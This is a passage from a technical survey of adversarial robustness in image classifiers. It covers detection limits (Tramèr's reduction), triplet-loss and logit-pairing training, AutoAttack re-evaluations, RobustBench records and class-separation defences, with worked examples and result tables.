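The extra cluster clearly helps in these tests, but the method beats TRADES with a confidence threshold only at budgets larger than those used in training (0.3 and 0.03) and against some kinds of change that it did not train on. When the attacker could change the pixel values by 50 in total on CIFAR-10, attacks on the method succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 98% and 99% for the two adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, when the attacker could change only 25 pixels, the extra cluster raised the attack success rate from 12% to 45%.

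The advantage also depends on the threshold. Joe and colleagues calculated the AUC, which covers all thresholds, and averaged it across classes. Against untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, the average was 69% for their detector, 89% for adversarial training and 91% for TRADES. The adversarially trained networks might therefore do better at a threshold that allows a false-alarm rate above 1%.

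Most attacks that succeed here must still land close to a false class centre, because the detector rejects anything farther away. The training has made that region harder to reach, but 40% of attacks succeed at the standard budget.

### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at a budget of $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, with an error rate no higher than the detector's. The difference in difficulty between detecting an attacked truck and recognising it as a truck is therefore smaller than it seems, even though the detector can refuse to answer.

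A detector is robust here if it accepts the natural image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of that image within the budget. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Suppose that a detector is robust in this sense on a truck image $x$ at a budget of 8/255. The new classifier receives an attacked version $\hat x$, which differs from $x$ by at most 4/255 per pixel value. It works as follows:

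1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within 4/255 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

The search must find something, because the original truck $x$ is within 4/255 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality,

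$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \leq \frac{4}{255} + \frac{4}{255} = \frac{8}{255}$$

The detector is robust on $x$ up to 8/255, so if it accepts $x'$, it must label $x'$ "truck". The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at 4/255, a detector can reject any image if the classifier gives a different label to some image within 4/255 of it. This detector is robust at 8/255, although it also rejects natural images on which the classifier was not robust.

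Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within a budget is far too slow for a neural network. A strong detector therefore implies only a classifier that nobody could run. But according to Tramèr, computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already classify every attacked training image in CIFAR-10 correctly, but it does much worse on new images, which suggests a shortage of data, and the construction needs no extra data. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at test time would help, so the theorem can't prove that a particular detector fails, only that its success would be surprising.

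He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For each, he added up the false alarms, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors to get a lower bound on the accuracy it claimed, then compared this with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the budget. The claims of 12 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. All three of the detectors above were among them:

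| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST, Euclidean 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Most of these claims came from tests against fixed attacks, which Tramèr treats as estimates of the worst case. Testing against an adaptive attack does not always make a claim reliable. The claimed accuracy of one MNIST detector was at least 74% against adaptive attacks at a Euclidean budget of 8.9. That budget is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8.

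Certified defences are a useful check because their accuracy is mathematically guaranteed, so testing with a weak attack can't inflate it. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 39% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. A certified detector from separate work reached 37% at 8/255, almost exactly what the theorem suggests.

Joe and colleagues' results look believable by this standard. Their network classified 84% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly, and about 60% of those withstood the untargeted attack at roughly 8/255, so its accuracy with detection was about 50%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% accuracy at 4/255, and Tramèr's reverse construction could turn it into a detector with the same accuracy at 8/255, given unlimited time to search.

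## Training attacked images back towards their true class

Mao and colleagues tried to bring attacked images back to their true class by adding their triplet loss to adversarial training, a year before Joe and colleagues gave successful attacks a separate cluster. The triplet loss made a CIFAR-10 network somewhat more robust, but most of the robustness came from adversarial training. The large gains since then have come mainly from more training images and bigger networks.

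### The triplet loss

Face-recognition systems already used triplet losses, which compare three images at a time: an anchor, a positive from the same class as the anchor, and a negative from a different class. Normally all three are natural images. Mao and colleagues made the anchor an attacked image $x'_a$ and kept the positive $x_p$ and the negative $x_n$ natural:

$$L_{trip} = \max\left(0,\; D(h(x'_a), h(x_p)) - D(h(x'_a), h(x_n)) + \alpha\right)$$

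Here $D$ is the cosine distance between penultimate-layer features and $\alpha$ is the margin. The loss is zero once the attacked image is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least $\alpha$. The full training loss for one triplet is

$$L_{CE}(f(x'_a), y) + \lambda_1 L_{trip} + \lambda_2\left(\|h(x'_a)\| + \|h(x_p)\| + \|h(x_n)\|\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The last term keeps the feature vectors short, which the triplet loss cannot do because cosine distance ignores length. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 2, $\lambda_2$ to 0.001 and $\alpha$ to 0.03.

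Suppose that features have only two dimensions, the first large for trucks and the second large for birds. An attacked truck has features (3, 4), a natural truck (4, 3) and a natural bird (5, 12). The attacked truck's cosine distance is 0.040 to the natural truck and 0.031 to the bird, so with a margin of 0.03 the triplet loss is 0.040 − 0.031 + 0.03 = 0.039. If training moves the attacked truck to (1, 1) and leaves the other two in place, the distances become 0.010 and 0.075. The difference of 0.065 is larger than the margin, so the loss is zero and stops pulling the attacked truck towards the natural one, even though the two are still apart.

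A bird with features (0, 1) would have been a poor negative. It is 0.2 away from the attacked truck's starting point, so the loss would have been zero from the outset and the network would have learned nothing. Most randomly chosen negatives are easy in this way. Mao and colleagues therefore draw a batch of natural images, 500 for CIFAR-10, and use the image from another class that is closest to the attacked one. Searching the whole training set would take too long, and earlier work on triplet losses had found that the very hardest negatives slow down learning.

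The loss uses the attacked image as the anchor because the anchor appears in both distances. If a natural truck were the anchor and the attacked truck the positive, the loss would still pull the two together, but it would push the natural truck, rather than the attacked one, away from the birds.

Training uses PGD on the cross-entropy loss, without the triplet term, which is the same kind of attack as in plain adversarial training.

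### What the triplet loss gained

Mao and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255, first from one random starting point and then from 20. With 20 starts, an image counts as correctly classified only if all 20 attacks fail.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Natural images | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 45.7 | 45.2 |
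| Logit pairing | 89.8 | 48.5 | 46.0 |
| Triplet loss, random negative | 81.0 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| Triplet loss, natural anchor | 86.2 | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| Triplet loss, full method | 86.2 | 51.6 | 50.0 |

Adding the triplet loss to adversarial training raises accuracy under the stronger test by 4.8 points and lowers accuracy on natural images by about one point. Most of the nine-point drop in natural accuracy relative to the undefended network comes from adversarial training.

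The version with random negatives looks much better than plain adversarial training when the attack uses one start, but its lead almost disappears when the attack uses 20. It also has the lowest natural accuracy in the table. Choosing a nearby negative therefore seems to provide most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, while the choice of anchor adds less than a point.

The size of the batch searched for negatives matters less. With batches of 250 to 2,000 images, accuracy under single-start PGD stayed between 50.2% and 51.2%. The run with 500 images scored 50.5%, while the main network, trained with the same batch size, scored 51.6%. The two runs may have differed in other settings, but the gap suggests that differences of about a percentage point between these networks mean little.

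On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.3 and 20 starts, accuracy under attack rose from 93.9% with adversarial training to 96.8% with the triplet loss, and natural accuracy also rose slightly. Choosing the negatives at random worked almost as well (96.7%). On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose only from 19.3% to 20.5%, while natural accuracy fell from 44.8% to 40.9%. That gain is hard to attribute to the triplet loss, because Mao and colleagues started from the adversarially trained network and trained it further.

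Adding the triplet loss to adversarial training removed about half of the remaining errors under attack on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and less than 2% on Tiny ImageNet. The false-class distance ratio $r$ also improved most on MNIST and least on Tiny ImageNet. One would expect this pattern if moving attacked images out of false classes made the network more robust. But the evidence is weak because the three datasets differ in many other ways, and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 improved only from 34.8% to 35.4% accuracy under attack.

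The tests of individual settings on MNIST also weaken the case that the geometry explains the gain in robustness. With no triplet loss, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 94.8%. Giving the triplet loss a weight $\lambda_1$ of only 0.025 raised accuracy to 96.3%, and a weight twenty times as large, 0.5, raised it to 97.0%. A margin of zero worked about as well as the best margin (96.6% against 96.7%). Applying the triplet loss to a lower layer or to the logits lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

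The network with no triplet loss has exactly the same score as the adversarially trained one, so it is presumably the same network and also lacks the penalty on feature length. Some of the rise from 94.8% to 96.3% could therefore come from shorter features. A network with the length penalty but no triplet loss would have settled this, but Mao and colleagues don't report one.

The triplet network also did better against kinds of attack it had not trained on. Its largest gain on CIFAR-10 was against DeepFool, where accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, but that attack ran for only two steps. The gain was about four percentage points against PGD with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change.

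### Neighbours and detection

If the training worked by moving attacked images back among images of their true class, their nearest neighbours should predict that class more often, and they do, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours gave the correct class for 51.7% of attacked images in the triplet network, compared with 47.5% after plain adversarial training. The figure rose from 93.0% to 97.0% on MNIST and from 20.2% to 20.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

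In each case the vote is about as accurate as the network's own answer. The triplet loss therefore seems to keep more images in their true class without bringing many of the remaining fooled images close enough to that class for their neighbours to correct the label. In the t-SNE plot, for example, the attacked trucks are at the edge of the bird cluster but evidently not among the other trucks.

The advantage could still help a detector. In Mao and colleagues' Gaussian detection test, the triplet network had a higher AUC than the other robust networks, by up to 3.7 points on MNIST, 6.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 test used attacks at 25/255, where the triplet loss separates attacked images from the false class much more clearly than at 8/255. The attacks did not try to evade the detector, and adaptive attacks have defeated similar detectors, so the gains apply only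 when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

### Logit pairing and its re-evaluation

The strongest rival in the CIFAR-10 table had a troubled history. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, observed that adversarial training gives a natural truck and its attacked version the same label, but doesn't tell the network that these two images are more alike than two different trucks. They added a penalty on the difference between their logits. For a batch of $m$ images, with $z(x)$ as the vector of logits and $J$ as the adversarial training loss, the total is

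$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z(x_i) - z(x'_i)\|^2$$

If an attack changes an image's truck and bird logits from (9, 2) to (6, 5), the logit-pairing penalty is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$ before weighting, even though the predicted label is still correct. Logit pairing pulls an attacked image towards its own original but, unlike the triplet loss, doesn't compare it with images of another class (negatives).

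On ImageNet, logit pairing reportedly reached 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mix of natural and attacked images. The attacks ran for at most ten steps.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6% under targeted attacks and 0.1% under untargeted ones. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks.

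Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why short attacks had failed. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lower near the original image, so PGD needed more steps to climb it but still reached the top. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the training objective they examined differed substantially from ordinary adversarial training, because it applied the classification loss to natural images and used attacked ones only in the pairing penalty.

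That left open whether pairing helps when a network does train on attacked images. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared networks with and without the penalty, using larger steps and up to 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. When all the training images were attacked, the results were:

| Accuracy under the strongest PGD (%) | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 |
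|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| With logit pairing | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

Pairing made almost no difference on two datasets and lowered accuracy on the third, but it helped by 1.7 to 4.1 points when only half of the training images were attacked. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains came from real robustness or from a loss surface that was still too bumpy for their attack. Mao and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since pairing's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank from 2.8 points to 0.8 when they increased the number of attack starts.

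Logit pairing may also have less to do with geometry than its name suggests. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyses it as a form of logit regularisation, a penalty that restrains the logits. Shrinking every logit also shrinks the difference between the two images' logits, so a network can lower the pairing penalty without treating the images as more alike. The penalty on feature length in the triplet method may have a similar effect.

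### AutoAttack

The logit-pairing episode showed how much a robustness figure can depend on the number of steps, the step size and the number of starts. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a test that leaves the evaluator none of these choices. Their AutoAttack consists of four attacks, and a network gets credit for an image only if all four fail:

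- **Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss** starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if progress has been poor.
- **Auto-PGD on a ratio of logits** tries up to nine false classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's outputs and no gradients.

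The ratio of logits corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. In its untargeted form, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a truck image with logits of 9 for truck, 5 for car and 4 for bird, it equals −(9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = −0.8. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this value and the network's label unchanged. The cross-entropy gradient, however, then becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. A network can therefore look robust to ordinary PGD merely because its logits are large.

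Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all but one case, and by more than ten points in 13. The triplet network held up fairly well by this standard:

| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Natural accuracy (%) | Published robust accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
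| Adversarial training with the triplet loss | 86.2 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| Adversarial training, wider network, stopped early | 85.3 | 58 | 53.4 |
| Adversarial training with extra images | 89.7 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

The first two rows are a close comparison because both networks have the same architecture and the first is probably Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline. Its natural accuracy exactly matches the figure they list (87.14%). The triplet loss adds 3.4 points under AutoAttack, compared with 4.8 under PGD with 20 starts. An undefended network scores zero, so adversarial training accounts for about 93% of the triplet network's robust accuracy and the added terms for about 7%.

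Plain adversarial training, which has no term for distances in feature space, overtook the triplet network. The ResNet-50 beat it by almost two points, and the wider network beat it by six. The wider network's advantage comes partly from stopping training at the right time, because adversarially trained networks can become less robust on new images while still improving on the training set. A gain of 3.4 points is real progress on a fixed architecture and training recipe, but changing the recipe made a bigger difference.

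### Aligning features with another model

Later work also pulls attacked images towards better positions in feature space, but uses different targets. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use features from an image-generating diffusion model as targets. They add slight noise to an unattacked image, of a truck for example, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the features from one of its inner layers. During adversarial training, an added loss raises the cosine similarity between those features and the classifier's features for the attacked version of the same image. A small extra network translates between the two feature spaces.

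Like logit pairing, this method uses no negative example, but its target is a diffusion model's features, which stay fixed while the classifier trains. In logit pairing, the target is the classifier's own output for the natural image, so the classifier can reduce the penalty by changing that output.

Huang and colleagues tested the alignment with different numbers of synthetic training images, which a diffusion model also generated. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

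| Synthetic images | Network | Without alignment (%) | With alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| 20 million | Vision transformer | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.3 | 72.0 |

Alignment improves robustness in every row, and it also raises natural accuracy, by 4.6 points when there are no synthetic images. But the data affects robustness much more. Going from 1 million to 20 million synthetic images, with longer training, made the same network four points more robust, while alignment added less than one point.

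Whether pulling attacked images towards a stable target helps also depends on the target's content. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images, accuracy with 1 million synthetic images fell to 62.6%, lower than without any alignment.

They also measured how many directions in feature space the classifier needs. They ranked the directions by how much natural images vary along them and kept only the top few. As they added directions, accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. With plain adversarial training, that accuracy peaked at nine directions, while accuracy on natural images came within 1% of its full value only at 14. Attacks thus seem to do disproportionate harm through directions in which natural images vary little, even in a robust network. Kamoi and Kobayashi's detector used such directions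 to recognise attacked images in an undefended network.

### The record in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop during classification, because adaptive attacks have often broken them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 networks listed for the 8/255 budget. The most robust correctly classifies 75.3% of attacked images and 93.6% of natural images, compared with 99.5% of natural images for the best undefended classifier. The listed networks date from 2018 to 2024, so the record is two years old.

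Most of that 75.3% comes from very large-scale adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the underlying network on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50,000 in the real training set, and reached 73.7%. They used the TRADES loss, whose penalty on changed outputs resembles logit pairing but has remained effective against strong attacks. It lacks the triplet loss's distinguishing feature, the push away from natural images of other classes.

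In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added the last 1.6 points without further training. They froze the network and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel over the training set. Their method replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. If a channel has a mean of 0.50 and the threshold is 0.05, a value of 0.47 becomes 0.50, while 0.62 stays as it is. An attacker gains nothing from small shifts within that range, and the network loses little, because values near the mean carry little information about the image. The means are calculated over all classes, so the method does not move the features of an attacked truck image towards those of other trucks.

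The gradient is zero in the flat stretch around each mean, which can hinder a gradient-based attack even if a successful change exists. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, but an attack designed for the method would better test those 1.6 points.

Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, whereas their best network needed more than $10^{21}$.

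In a small study, they also found that people correctly label only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack produces against their best network. The others no longer look like their original class. In one example, people disagreed with the label "horse" after the attack. The "true class" of such images is in doubt, and a training method that pulled them back to it would teach the network labels that people disagree with.

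## Does spreading the classes apart make a network robust?

Training with the triplet loss is slow because it needs freshly generated attacks for every batch. If robustness came from the arrangement of the classes, natural images might be enough. Training would only have to put classes such as trucks and birds far apart in feature space, so that an attack had to move an image farther. Several research groups have built defences on this idea. Two of them reported accuracies of about 25% to 32% on attacked CIFAR-10 images without adversarial training, but stronger attacks lowered those figures to almost zero.

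### Pushing class prototypes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that attacks succeed mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space. They give each class a prototype $p_c$, a point that the network learns during training, and add this loss to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L_{PC} = \|h(x) - p_y\| - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\left(\|h(x) - p_j\| + \|p_y - p_j\|\right)$$

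The first term pulls an image's features towards the prototype of its own class. The sum pushes the features away from the other prototypes and the prototypes away from one another. If a truck's features sit exactly on the truck prototype and the other nine prototypes are each 10 units away, the loss is 0 − (10 + 10) = −20.

Mustafa and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs, then added the new loss at three depths of the network. PGD with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.01%. Adding the loss at one late layer raised this to 13.6%, and at all three depths to 27.2%. Including adversarial training as well raised it to 46.7%.

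They also looked for signs that the network resisted attacks only because its gradients were masked. Iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than one-step attacks, direct attacks lowered it more than attacks built using another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, all of which is expected when gradients are not masked. An attack on the combined loss, including the prototypes, lowered the two accuracies only to 27.1% and 44.8%.

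The attacks were still too weak. PGD ran for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks, on a network trained with this method whose published accuracy under attack was 32.3%. Auto-PGD with 100 steps on the ordinary cross-entropy loss cut that to 8.2%, and the four attacks together cut it to 0.3%. The gradient-free attack alone left accuracy at 33.9%, so the network did pass the test of doing worse against direct attacks. Such tests can expose a faulty evaluation, but passing them doesn't show that the attacks were strong.

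The 32.3% is closer to the result without adversarial training, so Croce and Hein's test probably doesn't settle how reliable the 46.7% is. One reason to doubt the 46.7% is that adversarial training raised accuracy on natural images from 90.5% to 91.9%, although it normally lowers that accuracy. The attacks used in training may have been too weak to teach the network much.

### Fixing the centres in advance

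Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar method by a different argument in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. Earlier work had shown that a robust classifier can need far more training images than an ordinary one. Since new labelled images are expensive, Pang and colleagues try to pack the features of the existing images more densely, so that each has enough neighbours of its own class for robust learning. Cross-entropy doesn't ensure this, because it depends only on the differences between logits, and the loss on an image of a truck can keep falling as its features move farther out.

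They replace cross-entropy with the squared distance to a fixed centre:

$$L_{MMC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|h(x) - \mu^*_y\|^2$$

MMC stands for Max-Mahalanobis center. An algorithm chooses the centres before training, gives them all a length of 10, and makes the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. For ten classes this produces the simplex of neural collapse, with every pair of centres 14.9 units apart. The network assigns an image to the nearest centre.

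| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Natural images (%) | 50-step PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy with a pull towards learned centres | 92.8 | 4.3 |
| Fixed centres, placed at random | 92.3 | 18.4 |
| Fixed centres, evenly spread | 92.7 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 53.9 |
| Adversarial training, evenly spread centres | 81.8 | 55.0 |

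Fixing the centres seems to matter most in these tests, and spreading them evenly adds another six points. But when the network trains on attacked images, the centres add only about one point at this budget.

For the networks with fixed centres, Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to the new loss, so that it pushed an image's features as far as possible from the centre of the true class. This is a poor goal for an attacker, because maximising this loss may move the features in a direction that doesn't change the label. Suppose a truck image's features start at the truck centre. Moving them 10 units straight outwards raises the loss to 50, but the truck centre is still the nearest, so the label stays the same. Moving them 7.5 units straight towards the bird centre reaches the decision boundary at a loss of only 28.

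Tramèr and colleagues aimed at the false centres instead. For each false class $i$ in turn, their attack minimises $\|h(x') - \mu^*_i\|^2$, and it succeeds if any of the nine attempts changes the label. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Pang and colleagues had used the same loss in their targeted tests, which left 26.6%, but apparently with one target per image. Trying every false class may account for much of the difference. (Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper contains no adaptive attacks, but the current version does report these attacks on the new loss.)

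Attacks on ordinary cross-entropy also often fail because the gaps between the logits are so large that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which is roughly minus the squared distance between two centres. Dividing the logits by a large constant helped the attack only a little, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%.

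Croce and Hein's results show that measured robustness can depend heavily on the loss the attack uses. A network with fixed centres and no adversarial training kept 89.5% accuracy when Auto-PGD used cross-entropy, but 0% when it used the ratio of logits.

| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Natural images (%) | Published accuracy under attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prototypes, Mustafa and colleagues | 89.2 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
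| Fixed centres, Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Fixed centres with adversarial training | 80.9 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |

(Some of the published figures differ from those given above, presumably because the papers report several networks.)

The network that combined fixed centres with adversarial training was slightly less robust than Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarially trained one, and six points less accurate on natural images. This comparison gives no evidence that the centres help, but it is not controlled, because the networks differ in other ways and nobody in these studies ran AutoAttack on Pang and colleagues' own baseline.

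Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it, because the attack used in training could no longer find good attacked images against the altered network. In one such case, with a different defence, a published accuracy of 50% fell to 0.16%.

### Why a wider gap can leave an image just as easy to attack

An attacker changes pixels, and the network turns that change into a movement in feature space. Let $m$ be the distance from an image's features to the nearest decision boundary. Let $L$ be the network's sensitivity, the largest distance that the features can move per unit of change in the image, with both measured in Euclidean terms. A change $\delta$ then moves the features by at most $L\,\|\delta\|$, so it cannot alter the label as long as

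$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{L}$$

Robustness in image space depends on this ratio. With Pang and colleagues' centres, an image exactly at the truck centre is 7.45 units from the boundary with the bird class. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. The table shows the effect of changing the gap or the sensitivity, using made-up sensitivities.

| | Distance to boundary | Sensitivity | Image change that is certainly safe |
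|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 7.45 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Gap and sensitivity both doubled | 14.9 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Gap doubled, same sensitivity | 14.9 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Same gap, lower sensitivity | 7.45 | 4 | 1.86 |

Only the last network is guaranteed to withstand every attack within the budget, and its classes are no farther apart than at the start.

We can double both the distance between classes and the features' sensitivity to changes in the image without any training, by multiplying every feature by two and halving the weights of the last layer. Each image keeps exactly the same logits, so every attack that worked before still works. A wider gap does help if the sensitivity stays the same, but a loss that only measures distances between features cannot ensure that.

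The images themselves also limit what the gap can achieve. Take a truck and a bird whose pixels differ by a total length $d$, and suppose that the network maps them to centres $D$ units apart. On the straight line from one picture to the other, the features must travel at least $D$ while the image changes by $d$, so the sensitivity is at least $D/d$. The boundary is $D/2$ from each centre, which gives

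$$\frac{m}{L} \leq \frac{D/2}{D/d} = \frac{d}{2}$$

The feature gap $D$ has cancelled out, so this guarantee can't exceed half the distance between the two pictures. That limit may be large, since photographs of trucks and birds usually differ a lot, but training the network to put the class centres further apart doesn't raise it.

Mustafa and colleagues state, without proof, a proposition that already includes both quantities in the ratio. If an attack within the budget can move any image's features by at most $\lambda$, a gap of more than $2\lambda$ between the closest images of different classes guarantees robustness. The reasoning holds, but their loss widens the gap without limiting $\lambda$. The network can also lower that loss just by making all its features larger, which doesn't make it more robust. In the example with the truck on its prototype, doubling every distance changes the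 loss from −20 to −40 but also doubles $\lambda$. Other parts of training may keep the features from growing.

Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the length of the centres, and their measurements show the role of sensitivity more clearly. They used Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack to look for the smallest change that fools each network. The average length was 0.07 for the undefended network, 0.17 with fixed centres, and 0.73 with fixed centres and adversarial training. The last two networks have identical centres. If an image starts at its centre, its features must travel 7.45 units in both, which works out at about 44 units per unit of image change in one network and 10 in the other. Adversarial training made the network about four times as robust by this measure without moving the centres at all. (These lengths are upper limits, because a better attack might find smaller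 changes.)

Packing each class's features densely doesn't guarantee robustness either. The density describes only where the network maps natural images, and it can map a slightly altered image of a truck outside the cluster of natural trucks. This is why PGD attacks still fool networks whose features have collapsed into tight clusters, and why networks trained with TRADES are robust without that collapse.

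Researchers still try to make networks robust by separating the classes. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points in three dimensions. It fixes the last layer's weight vectors as a simplex and adds losses that draw each class together and push similar classes apart. The paper reports that one network's accuracy under attack rose from 27.2% to 80.9%. Part of its evidence is t-SNE plots in which the classes overlap, but t-SNE is a poor guide to how well separated classes are. An attacker can also target fixed directions, as Tramèr and colleagues did with Pang's centres, and only tests against such attacks can show how much of the gain is real.

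### A separate block of features for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, call robustness "an emergent property of a well-engineered feature space". Their method divides the features into equal blocks, one per class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the remaining 12 belong to no class. Training then penalises activity outside an image's own block:

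$$L_{CCAR} = \frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j \in O_y} h_j^2$$

Here $O_y$ is the set of features that don't belong to class $y$. Suppose there are three classes with two features each, and a truck has the features (3, 2, 0.5, 0, 0.1, 0), the first two of which belong to the truck class. The penalty is (0.25 + 0 + 0.01 + 0)/4 = 0.065. The truck's own two features don't add to it, however large they are. Samanta and colleagues add this penalty to cross-entropy with a weight of 3.

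The method separates the classes, raising the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them from 0.77 to 2.44 on CIFAR-100. It also copes well with wrong training labels. When 90% of the labels were noisy, a new linear layer fitted to the network's features reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training.

The paper's block structure arranges the class means in much the same way as the simplex of neural collapse, although the paper contrasts the two. Means in separate blocks are at right angles to one another. If they also have equal lengths, subtracting their average from each one gives exactly the NC2 simplex. The blocks control which features a class uses, but they don't spread the class means any better than neural collapse does.

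Samanta and colleagues also derive what they call certified robustness. They assume that a truck's features lie entirely in the truck block and that each weight vector lies in the block of its own class. The bird logit is then zero, and a change $\delta$ to the features can produce a wrong label only if its length exceeds

$$\tau = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{w_y \cdot h}{\|w_y - w_k\|}$$

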